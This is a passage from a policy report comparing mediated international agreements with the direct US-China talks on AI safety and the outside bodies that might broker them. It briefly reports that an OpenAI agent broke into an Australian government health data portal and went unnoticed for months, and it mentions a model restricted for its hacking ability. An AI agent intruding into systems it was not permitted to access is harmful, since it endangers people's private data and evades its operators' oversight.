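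China was a much more powerful broker, supplying much of North Korea's imported oil and food. From 2003 it hosted and chaired the Six-Party Talks, which also included the two Koreas, the United States, Japan and Russia. In September 2005 Chinese diplomats drafted a joint statement in which North Korea promised to give up its nuclear weapons and the parties agreed to discuss its demand for a new reactor "at an appropriate time". The next day North Korea said it must have the reactor before giving up its weapons.

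Meanwhile, the US Treasury accused a bank in Macau of laundering North Korean money, and the authorities there froze about $25 million. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The talks recovered, and North Korea shut down Yongbyon in 2007, but the parties then quarrelled over what inspectors could examine. North Korea left the talks in April 2009, after the Security Council condemned a rocket launch. China could have put much more pressure on North Korea by cutting off its oil, but Chinese leaders feared a collapse on their border. A mediator has less influence if the parties know it is reluctant to use its resources.

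### Grain ships in the Black Sea

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 closed Ukraine's main ports and pushed up world food prices. On 22 July the United Nations and Turkey brokered an agreement to let grain ships through. Russia and Ukraine each signed a separate copy with the two brokers, so they didn't have to sign anything with each other. Turkey controls the straits the ships had to use, and it hosted a joint centre in Istanbul. Inspectors from Russia, Ukraine, Turkey and the UN searched the ships for weapons and other forbidden cargo.

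The Black Sea grain deal combined Russian inspectors with neutral ones from Turkey and the UN. This reassured Russia but also let it slow exports by delaying inspections. In October 2022 Russia suspended its participation after an attack on its fleet. Turkish and UN inspectors kept working, ships kept sailing, and Russia came back within days. At that point, Turkey and the UN were strong enough to keep the agreement going without one of the parties.

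The Black Sea grain agreement ran for 120 days at a time, and Russia later agreed only to 60-day extensions. In a separate memorandum, the UN had promised to help Russia export its own food and fertiliser, but Russia complained that its agricultural bank was still shut out of the SWIFT payment system, which the UN had no power to change. Russia left on 17 July 2023, after ships had carried almost 33 million tonnes of food under the agreement. Ukraine then opened its own route along the western coast, partly because its attacks had pushed the Russian fleet back.

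### Money and rivers

The World Bank's mediation between India and Pakistan produced a much longer-lasting agreement. The border drawn between the two countries in 1947 cut through the canals that carried water from the Indus and its tributaries. India, which was larger and lay upstream, briefly cut off some of Pakistan's water in 1948. The Bank offered to help in 1951. It first hoped the two countries would run the rivers together, but they couldn't agree, so in 1954 it proposed dividing the rivers between them.

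The 1960 treaty gave the three eastern rivers to India and most of the water of the three western ones to Pakistan. Pakistan then needed new canals and dams to replace the water it lost. To build them, the Bank raised almost $900 million from donors, its own loans and India. India paid only about a fifth of this, $174 million according to The Tribune's *Indias national interests at heart of Indus Treaty debate, says analyst*. The rest came from outside the dispute, so the Bank increased the resources the two countries had to divide.

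The Indus Waters Treaty survived three wars, but India suspended it on 23 April 2025, a day after gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam in Kashmir. India said the suspension would last until Pakistan gave up support for cross-border terrorism. It also had older complaints about delays to its hydropower projects.

On 31 August 2026, Pakistan won a ruling from a court of arbitration that the Indus Waters Treaty is still in force and that India must uphold it and limit work on a hydroelectric plant, according to The Straits Times' *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says* (2026). India says the court is illegal. Khan (2026), in *The river in between*, explains that the World Bank appointed both a neutral expert and the chairman of the court in 2022, and that India thinks the two can't consider the same issue at once. The Bank had warned of "practical and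 legal challenges". The expert should report around July 2027, according to Pakistan Times' *Pakistan rejects India’s objections to Indus Waters Treaty arbitration ruling*.

India accepted the World Bank as a mediator in 1960 but rejects the ruling of an arbitration court the Bank helped to appoint. The ruling may cause India some diplomatic embarrassment, but the court can't make it comply.

### Two rivals without a broker

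Argentina and Brazil were nuclear rivals. Both had secret enrichment plants in the 1980s, and both rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as unfair. After military rule ended in both countries, their presidents began visiting each other's nuclear sites. In 1991 the two governments set up a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country's inspectors check the other's plants.

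ABACC is still working after 35 years. Each side relies on its own nationals, as in the American and Soviet missile inspections. The two countries were able to create the system without trusting a third party, though the IAEA joined it through a four-way agreement later in 1991 and carries out its own checks.

The Argentine-Brazilian case may be a better guide to an AI agreement than the Iranian cases, because the United States and China are also roughly equal rivals. But Argentina and Brazil had much less to fear from each other than the United States and China do. Neither had a bomb, they had settled a serious dispute over dams in 1979, and their new civilian governments wanted to limit the power of their armed forces. These conditions may explain ABACC's success better than the absence of a broker does.

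### Did the mediation fail, or did a party leave?

The table counts each agreement's life from signing until a party left or stopped complying.

| Case | Broker | What the broker brought | Who resisted | How long it lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indus Waters Treaty, 1960 | World Bank | Proposals and money | Pakistan at first, India later | 64 years | India suspended it in 2025 |
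| Agreed Framework, 1994 | Jimmy Carter | Access to Kim Il Sung | Officials in Washington | 8 years | Enrichment dispute; oil stopped; inspectors expelled |
| Argentine-Brazilian inspectorate, 1991 | None | – | Military and nuclear officials | 35 years so far | Still working |
| Six-Party statement, 2005 | China | Venue, drafts, influence over North Korea | North Korea and the United States | 3½ years, with breaks | North Korea left in 2009 |
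| Fuel swap, 2010 | Brazil and Turkey | Draft and storage of uranium | United States, France, Russia | Never took effect | New sanctions |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Oman, then the EU | Secret channel, coordination, sanctions relief | Opponents in Washington and Tehran | Under 3 years | United States left in 2018 |
| Black Sea grain, 2022 | UN and Turkey | Inspectors, site, help with Russian exports | Russia | 1 year | Russia left in 2023 |
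| Islamabad Memorandum, 2026 | Pakistan and Qatar | Messages, venue, drafting | Both sides | 3 weeks | Fighting resumed |

One way to judge the mediators is to look at what the parties were arguing about when the agreement ended. The mediation was partly at fault if they were arguing over wording a mediator had left vague or a promise the mediator couldn't keep. If the terms were clear and a party no longer wanted the agreement, the mediation probably wasn't to blame.

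By this test, mediation wasn't the main reason the 2015 deal ended or India suspended the Indus treaty. Trump understood what the United States had promised and thought it a bad bargain, and India acted after a terrorist attack. The Islamabad Memorandum is the clearest case where mediation was the main reason, since the parties went back to fighting over a sentence that each read differently. The Six-Party statement had a similar weakness. Russia left the grain agreement partly because the UN had promised help that depended on Western governments and banks, and partly to put pressure on Ukraine. In 2010 the mediation itself failed because Brazil and Turkey never had the agreement of the countries that mattered most.

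It may be unfair to blame the mediators for vague wording. Mohanad Hage Ali of the Carnegie Middle East Centre, quoted by Geo News, says that the memorandum's vagueness "reflected the difficulty of the issues". The parties might not have signed a clearer text, and three weeks without fighting had some value. But the mediation may be partly responsible even for a deliberate withdrawal, if a different agreement would have given the parties more to lose by leaving.

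The stronger party left the 2015 deal, the grain agreement and the Indus treaty. It could usually do so because it had less to lose from going back to the old situation. North Korea was weak when it left the Six-Party Talks, but by then it had tested a bomb and needed a deal less. A mediator can help a weaker state get a promise from a stronger one, but none of these mediators could make the stronger state keep it.

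Mediators with more resources don't have a clearly better record. Agreements brokered by well-resourced mediators (the World Bank, China, and the UN with Turkey) lasted 23 years on average, compared with just under 3 years for those brokered by poorly resourced ones (Carter, Brazil with Turkey, Oman with the EU, and Pakistan with Qatar). But without the Indus treaty, the first group's average falls to about 2.3 years. This grouping is also debatable, since the EU could lift sanctions and Qatar holds $6 billion of Iran's frozen money.

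The purpose of the resources seems to matter more than their size. The World Bank's money paid for canals and dams, and once Pakistan had them, India couldn't take them back. China's oil and the EU's trade could be cut off at any time. This suggests that a broker does best when it can pay for something lasting early on, but the evidence is mainly from one treaty.

These cases were chosen because they are well known or useful to compare, so they aren't a representative sample of mediated agreements. Crises over nuclear weapons attract attention, so a selection like this can easily overlook agreements that work quietly. In 1981, for example, Algeria mediated the agreement that freed American hostages in Iran, and the tribunal set up under it was still hearing claims between the two governments more than 40 years later. If that case replaced the Islamabad Memorandum in the table, a broker with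 few resources would have one of the longest-lasting agreements, and Iran and the United States would look much more capable of keeping an agreement.

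## Why do the United States and China discuss AI safety directly?

Like Argentina and Brazil when they discussed their nuclear plants, the United States and China have discussed AI without a mediator, though they have agreed on far less. Officials on both sides have explained why they want to talk and why they resist limits, but they have said much less about why they talk without a mediator. The most likely reasons are that the two presidents and their trade officials already meet often, and that the modest steps they have agreed on need little outside help. Beliefs about which country is ahead seem to affect how far the talks go more than they affect who takes part.

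### From Woodside to Washington

Six rounds of meetings make up most of the official record.

| Date | Place | What the two sides agreed | Part played by a third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Woodside, California | To hold government talks on AI | None reported |
| May 2024 | Geneva | Nothing specific | Switzerland was the venue |
| November 2024 | Lima | Humans should control the use of nuclear weapons | Peru hosted the wider summit |
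| May 2026 | Beijing | To start a new government dialogue | None reported |
| September 2026 | New York and Washington | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | None reported |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen | More cooperation, and an unwritten understanding on military AI | None reported |

The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that President Xi Jinping and his foreign minister had seemed serious about an emergency line for AI when they met the Americans at Woodside, a town south of San Francisco. After the Woodside meeting, officials from the two governments met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Four people who attended the Geneva talks told the newspaper that the Americans arrived with high hopes and soon lost them. The Chinese delegates treated the danger of AI escaping human control as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to US export controls on chips.

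Switzerland hosted the meeting, and the two governments ran it themselves. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with support from the technology ministries. The two sides published separate accounts and no joint statement. Geopolitechs infers that Washington wanted to manage particular risks, while Beijing saw the meeting more as a way to stabilize the whole relationship. Switzerland does not appear to have worked out an agenda with both sides beforehand, as a neutral drafter might have.

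In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This didn't require either country to give up weapons or admit inspectors. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but that the team didn't seem particularly interested.

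The Trump administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic developed Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company restricted access to it. Officials said that alarm over Mythos in Washington and Beijing had led to quiet discussions about reviving the emergency line. But Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told the newspaper that almost no US policymakers favoured formal talks with China on governing AI.

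President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The Chinese foreign ministry then announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said it could begin within four to eight weeks, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The dialogue took about four months to begin.

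Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led the first session in New York in September, days before Xi came to Washington. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the United States proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The session took place during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Diplomats and security officials had led the earlier Geneva talks, but AI was now part of a working trade channel. This gave AI senior attention and regular meetings, but it also put AI in the same channel as the dispute over chips.

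At their summit in Washington that week, Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue and a direct channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House fact sheet left unclear which incidents would count and what each side would tell the other. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) In mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

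The channel may not exist yet. In a Chinese state television report from early October, 央视新闻's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, said he understood that it was already running. Later statements give little support to his claim. On 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman wouldn't say when the new dialogue would first meet and told the reporter to ask the department in charge, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应*. In November Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to set up.

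Each government also needs domestic reporting rules before a channel can be of much use. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that each country would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about them.

The OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government health data portal illustrates why the first step matters. According to CCTV News (央视新闻), the intrusion happened in June, but OpenAI noticed it only in August and told Australia on 10 September. For most of that time, a hotline between governments would have been useless because no government had anything to report.

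### What came out of Shenzhen

According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that Washington wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also said that neither country should have illusions about their differences.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, with Xi calling for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and Trump calling for cooperation. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in that account. The United States had not published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces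 Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared.

The most definite result concerned military AI. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement. This extends the Lima understanding beyond nuclear weapons, but it has weaker backing. Both governments confirmed the Lima wording, but no written statement released after the Shenzhen talks included the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has publicly explained how it would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

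The standard is also loose. 央视新闻 recounts a CNN report about an American patrol that prepared to board a merchant ship because an AI tool had wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material. An officer rechecked the intelligence just in time. This supports keeping people involved, but people were already involved when the preparations began. To be useful, the understanding would have to specify what the human must check, and when.

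Trump also said on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The day before, he had told NBC that both leaders favoured at least some minimal limits. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions (張, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, in Chinese). The Chinese embassy in Washington was vaguer still, saying that the two countries should communicate more, prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to 聯合新聞網's *川普稱與習近平對AI監管有共識 將合作制定安全規範*.

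So Shenzhen mostly produced promises of further talks. The same Taiwanese news site, 聯合新聞網, reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November for the next session of the AI dialogue and were preparing it through the trade channel. Because the report predates the session, it doesn't establish whether the session took place or what it produced, and no other outlet confirms the date. Trump and Xi were also due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

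### Washington wants to stay ahead

After the Beijing summit, Trump told Fox News that the United States was "leading China by a lot" and that it was hard to propose guardrails while the two countries were competing. Bessent, however, told CNBC that the two "A.I. superpowers" would talk because China was substantially behind but still had a very advanced industry. He wanted them to agree on practices that would keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. Geopolitechs reproduces both interviews.

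Limits on AI development might slow either country down, whereas talks about terrorists wouldn't. Mehta told the Los Angeles Times that many in Washington see AI as a winner-take-all race. In November Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. On this view, an agreement that narrowed the lead would make the United States less safe, even if both sides kept to it.

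American officials also worry that the US lead in AI is less secure than it appears. In April the White House accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation, though its memo didn't accuse the Chinese government of approving this. Distillation means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. If it works well enough, China could catch up without matching American spending on chips, and a limit on compute would do little to prevent that.

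Past agreements have made some Americans wary too. The Los Angeles Times reports that Washington came to regret the terms of China's entry into the World Trade Organization and a cybersecurity agreement reached under President Obama, believing that both had put American companies at a disadvantage. In this account, China wins concessions by saying it is behind. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, advised the Trump administration to base its expectations on American interests.

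Trump has repeatedly rejected international limits on AI. In September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, just before seeing Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). Roytburg contrasts these statements with the incident channel that Bessent was proposing at the same time. Trump attacked "globalist regulation" again at the APEC summit, a day before he announced the joint guardrails.

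These positions fit together better if Trump objects mainly to rules made by an international body. He said the guardrails would be for "the two of us", and in May he had described the race in almost the same words. That is the closest he has come to explaining why the talks are bilateral, since a third country has little to add if only two matter. But a mediator, unlike a global regulator, could only suggest rules to the United States, and we can't tell from his speeches how he would respond to one. He may also have been thinking partly of voters, since he announced the guardrails while technology outages were causing him trouble at home.

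### Beijing suspects a trap

Sullivan says that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". He dealt with them for years, but as a negotiator for the other side, so his account is second-hand evidence of what they think. But it matches what happened in Geneva, where the Chinese delegation responded to a discussion of AI risks by protesting about chips.

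Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote in May that cooperation must be reciprocal, with both countries exchanging incident reports and methods for testing models. She said China would not accept being "folded passively" into compliance schemes that the United States had defined alone. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, which summarises her view, warns that such views don't reflect official policy.

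Official statements are more general but suggest the same thing. In May China's foreign ministry said that China and the United States, as two major AI powers, should work together on developing and governing the technology. On 16 November Mao Ning, a ministry spokeswoman, was asked about an AI supply chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries. She answered that AI was the shared wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). Chinese state television went further in October, reporting a view that Washington keeps its monopoly by refusing multilateral cooperation and shutting China out.

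Several Chinese experts want the talks to be direct and narrow. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and suggested exchanges on safety tests, exercises and incident notices. She worried that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards an effective system of governance. Cai partly disagreed because she also wanted to include poorer countries.

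Cai's complaint is about who writes the rules, so an outside drafter could address it. If engineers from several countries wrote a test for dangerous models, neither China nor the United States would be accepting the other's rules. Beijing might still suspect the engineers of favouring Washington, especially if they came from US allies. But her argument against American rules could just as easily lead China to accept a mediator as to refuse one.

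Chinese officials may also have cared less about the danger. Sullivan thinks they saw loss of control over AI as an abstract problem because China was focused on practical uses of AI in its economy, while American companies were racing to build a system that could do any intellectual task. Remler doubts they were so indifferent. He says many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", and some leaders of Chinese laboratories have said they may never catch up. Chinese officials' tone has changed since Geneva, and in Washington in September, Xi himself spoke of keeping AI under human control.

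### Chips are part of every conversation

Export controls are the most persistent obstacle. China protested about them in Geneva, and Roytburg lists looser controls among Xi's main requests for the September summit. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls again with a rule that took effect on the day of the meeting. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Companies need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although firms headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

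China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. An obvious option was to let China's ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States resume when its suspension ran out later in November. Yet chips didn't appear in the Chinese account of the presidents' meeting. Xi said only that the two countries should manage the disagreements they couldn't resolve and keep them from escalating. Both leaders seem to have protected the rest of the relationship by leaving chips to their officials.

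Export controls also make a limit on compute look much less fair to China. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 20. A freeze would keep the ratio at five to one, and so would halving both amounts. A shared ceiling of 100 would stop the United States and let China catch up, but only if China could get the chips. As long as the controls remain, all three limits could preserve the American lead, and a Chinese official could sincerely call any of them a trap.

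Washington could solve this by selling China more chips in return for limits, but it would be taking a bigger risk than Beijing because it couldn't easily take the chips back if China later broke its promise. The offer might also be worth less than it seems. Bessent said that China could buy Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, under licence but was ordering few while it tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind. Trump has suggested allowing sales of the more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best.

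American officials also disagree with each other. WGCU reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent has been more hawkish. A Chinese negotiator therefore can't be sure that one part of the government won't block a concession offered by another.

### Does a lead make talks easier or harder?

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks Trump's confidence in an American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions on AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. VOA reports that he thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

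The earlier bargaining model suggests how both could be right. Suppose two rivals compete for a prize of 100, and racing reduces each side's payoff by 10. The United States puts its chance of winning at 0.8, and China agrees that its own chance is 0.2. The United States then demands at least 80 − 10 = 70, and China at least 20 − 10 = 10. These minimum demands total 80, which leaves a bargaining range of 20. Now suppose China thinks it can catch up and puts its chance at 0.45. Its minimum demand rises to 35, and no deal is possible because the total of 105 exceeds the prize.

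In this model, the two sides fail to agree when they disagree about the gap, which is more likely when the race is close and each can find reasons to expect victory. A narrow gap alone doesn't prevent agreement. If both sides put their chances at 0.5, each demands 40 and the range is 20 again. A large lead also protects the leader from cheating, because a rival far behind can gain in secret for a while without overtaking it. This would give Trump the leeway that Chan describes.

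The model applies only loosely to what the two governments have discussed. Both could want incident notices whoever is ahead, because a notice doesn't divide up a prize. Their beliefs about who is ahead should matter much more for agreements to slow down or limit compute, and they have announced no such agreements. McGuire's explanation fits that pattern well. Chan's is harder to test, because Mythos increased both American confidence and American alarm. Trump might have agreed to talk because he felt secure, because he was worried, or both. The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times emphasised the worry.

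Expected advantage is a weaker explanation for avoiding mediators. A mediator can help most when rivals disagree about their odds of winning, so a close race should make mediation more attractive. The wish to hide secrets or a bluff could explain why a government refused an inspector, but not why it refused someone who would only host talks or draft text.

An expectation of winning the race also can't explain why China has chosen direct talks as readily as the United States has, since by most accounts China is behind. Perhaps each expects an advantage in the talks themselves, with Washington relying on its strength and Beijing hoping for concessions as the weaker party. That explanation is hard to check because almost any choice would fit it.

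A simpler explanation is that the two presidents already talk directly and value doing so. They met three times between May and November 2026. According to the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi told Trump that diplomacy between heads of state played an irreplaceable guiding role, referring to the whole relationship and not just AI. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in The Straits Times, thinks Beijing has a particular reason to stay close to Trump, because divisions within his administration are driving the latest chip controls. A neutral government couldn't give Xi the same access to Trump.

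If this is right, the preference for direct talks could weaken. Trump has two years left in office, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats in the new Congress to press for stricter chip controls from January. The trade truce also expires on 10 January 2027 unless the two countries extend it. If AI talks depend on the trade channel and that channel closes, Washington and Beijing might need a go-between to tell each other about an accident. Their position would then be much closer to that of the United States and Iran when Oman first carried messages between them.

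### Was a mediator offered and refused?

The reports on the official channel in the Los Angeles Times, VOA and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* do not mention any offer to mediate between the two governments on AI, or any refusal of one. Someone could still have made an offer in private. The public record therefore supports the claim that Washington and Beijing prefer direct talks, but not that they have rejected mediation.

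The preference for direct talks is weaker evidence against mediation than it looks, because both governments have shown some openness to outsiders. They met in Switzerland in 2024, and China wants the United Nations at the centre of global AI governance. An outside drafter could also be useful now, because the two governments have agreed to tell each other about incidents but have not said publicly what counts as one.

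## Which outside brokers are available for AI, and how have Washington and Beijing answered them?

Several outsiders could help Washington and Beijing decide what counts as an AI incident. Most have offered things such as a scientific report, a conference or a seat in a new organisation rather than mediation, and the two governments have publicly answered several of these offers. Those answers are only indirect evidence of how the governments would respond to mediation, but they suggest which outsiders each one distrusts and why.

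### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting of governments that makes the UN a host. The panel's 40 experts assess existing research on what AI can do and what harm it might cause. Negotiators could borrow the panel's definitions, so of the five roles it comes closest to drafter, though it doesn't write agreements.

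The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and China and Russia voted in favour along with many American allies, according to AP (2026). Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, said AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". She said the United States would not give authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and criticised how the UN had chosen the members. The UN said it had selected them from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review. Two of the members are American and two are Chinese.

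Lovelace's first objection hardly applies to the panel, which can't dictate anything, and it wouldn't apply to a mediator either. Her second objection is more of a problem, because if Washington thinks China can influence whom the UN appoints, it will distrust a UN drafter however little power the drafter has. The vote is fairly strong evidence of reluctance, because the United States refused a report it could have ignored.

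Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, took the same position at an AI summit in New Delhi that month. Mint's *'US totally rejects global AI governance'* quotes him complaining that forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue "maintain a general atmosphere of fear". In September he told the Security Council that international dialogue must not "drift towards global governance" and that each country should regulate AI for itself, according to News' *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026). The Trump administration agreed to its own dialogue with China the same week.

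China gave up little by voting for the panel. Its experts work from existing research and have no right to enter a Chinese laboratory, so the vote exposed no secrets. That lack of access also limits what the panel could do as an intermediary. Mediators seem to help most when they have their own information about both sides, and these experts don't know how good either country's unreleased models are. Their preliminary report of July 2026 covered seven broad subjects, from economics to child safety. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late for governments to act.

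Politics affects even a purely scientific body at the UN. Ukraine abstained because it objected to a Russian member. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists are credible only if they are free from political influence.

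The UN also has its own interests, and might not be an enthusiastic broker for a bargain between Washington and Beijing. Its Secretary-General, António Guterres, said in July that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI, and such a bargain would leave the decisions to very few countries. R. David Edelman, the former American official who takes part in a long-running unofficial dialogue with China, told Brookings that people at a UN conference in Geneva wanted an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. He called that "a tall order" because international organisations might be even slower than governments to keep up with the technology. He added that "intergovernmental" generally means companies aren't invited, although they developed much of AI.

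### China's own organisation

China has supported the UN while building an organisation that it leads. It proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). No member of the G7 or the European Union signed, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*. By November, La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* counted 38 founding countries, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement.

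WAICO's announced work is mostly technical. RCC, an organisation of telecommunications authorities from former Soviet countries, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising standards, making AI systems compatible and supporting open-source software. Writing standards is a form of drafting, but none of these functions involves settling differences between rivals. China has also promised 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), so countries have practical reasons to join whatever they think of its plans for governance.

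Reports differ on how WAICO relates to the UN. China Economic Review describes it as a way to shape global rules outside the UN system, while the Russian website Klerk.ru says it will rely on the UN as its central platform. Guterres attended the signing. He called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative President Xi Jinping proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

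In November 2026, shortly before President Trump came to Shenzhen, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, used a People's Daily article to invite the United States to join Waico. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*, which relays a South China Morning Post report, mentions no American reply. The offer was for membership, not mediation. An invitation in a Chinese newspaper was also easy for Beijing to make, and it may have been meant partly for other countries.

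Washington would have good reason to say no. It had no part in writing the agreement, WAICO's headquarters are in Shanghai, and several members are hostile to the United States. At the first WAICO summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official accused the United States and Israel of using AI in an attack that killed schoolchildren, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. As with the Baruch Plan of 1946, one rival has designed the international body that the other is supposed to trust, but this time the United States is the one being asked to trust it. WAICO's closeness to Beijing might make its advice more convincing there, but it has no obvious way to learn what Washington would accept.

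The United States has its own group of partners, Pax Silica, which cooperates on supply chains for chips and AI. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who hosted Pax Silica's June summit, urged governments to approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction. Singapore, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates have signed the group's declaration. They are among the countries most likely to be suggested as mediators, and their signatures give Beijing a reason to doubt their neutrality.

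### The network of safety institutes

National AI safety institutes are better equipped for technical work than the UN or WAICO. Britain and the United States announced the first two in 2023 to test advanced models. An international network of these institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Some of the institutes have run the same tests on the same models to see whether their results agree. The network could therefore draft common tests, and one of its members might check compliance.

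China was not a founding member of the network, which grew out of a statement by leaders at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. China took part only in the ministers' session there. In February 2025, Chinese research institutions formed their own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. China's absence from the founding group could reflect its own preference, the other members' preference or both.

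The American commitment has also weakened. The Trump administration replaced the US AI Safety Institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, Capri (2026) interprets this as a shift from safety towards winning the race against China. The new centre still tests models, so the change may affect technical cooperation less than politics.

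A network that includes only one of the two rivals can't act as a neutral checker for both. A single member might still be useful. For example, if the British institute and its Chinese counterpart ran the same tests and got the same results, each government could use its own side's findings without trusting a foreign tester. This would be more like the paired inspections of the Cold War than mediation.

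### Five possible go-betweens

Capri thinks that building international safety rules has fallen to "middle powers", countries with some technical ability but much less influence than the United States or China. He says many of them would make awkward mediators because most rely on American technology companies for critical infrastructure, and their alliances and mistrust of Beijing lead them to work with Silicon Valley first. The go-betweens in the table are less closely tied to one side than, say, Britain, but all have something to lose by annoying either side.

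| Country | What it has offered on AI | Role | Ties to the United States | Ties to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Research conferences, testing frameworks | Host and drafter | Data centres of American cloud companies; American chips | Largest trading partner |
| Switzerland | Venue for official talks in 2024 | Host | Represents American interests in Iran | Free-trade agreement |
| India | The 2026 AI summit | Host and drafter | Joint technology and defence programmes | Disputed border; both in the BRICS group |
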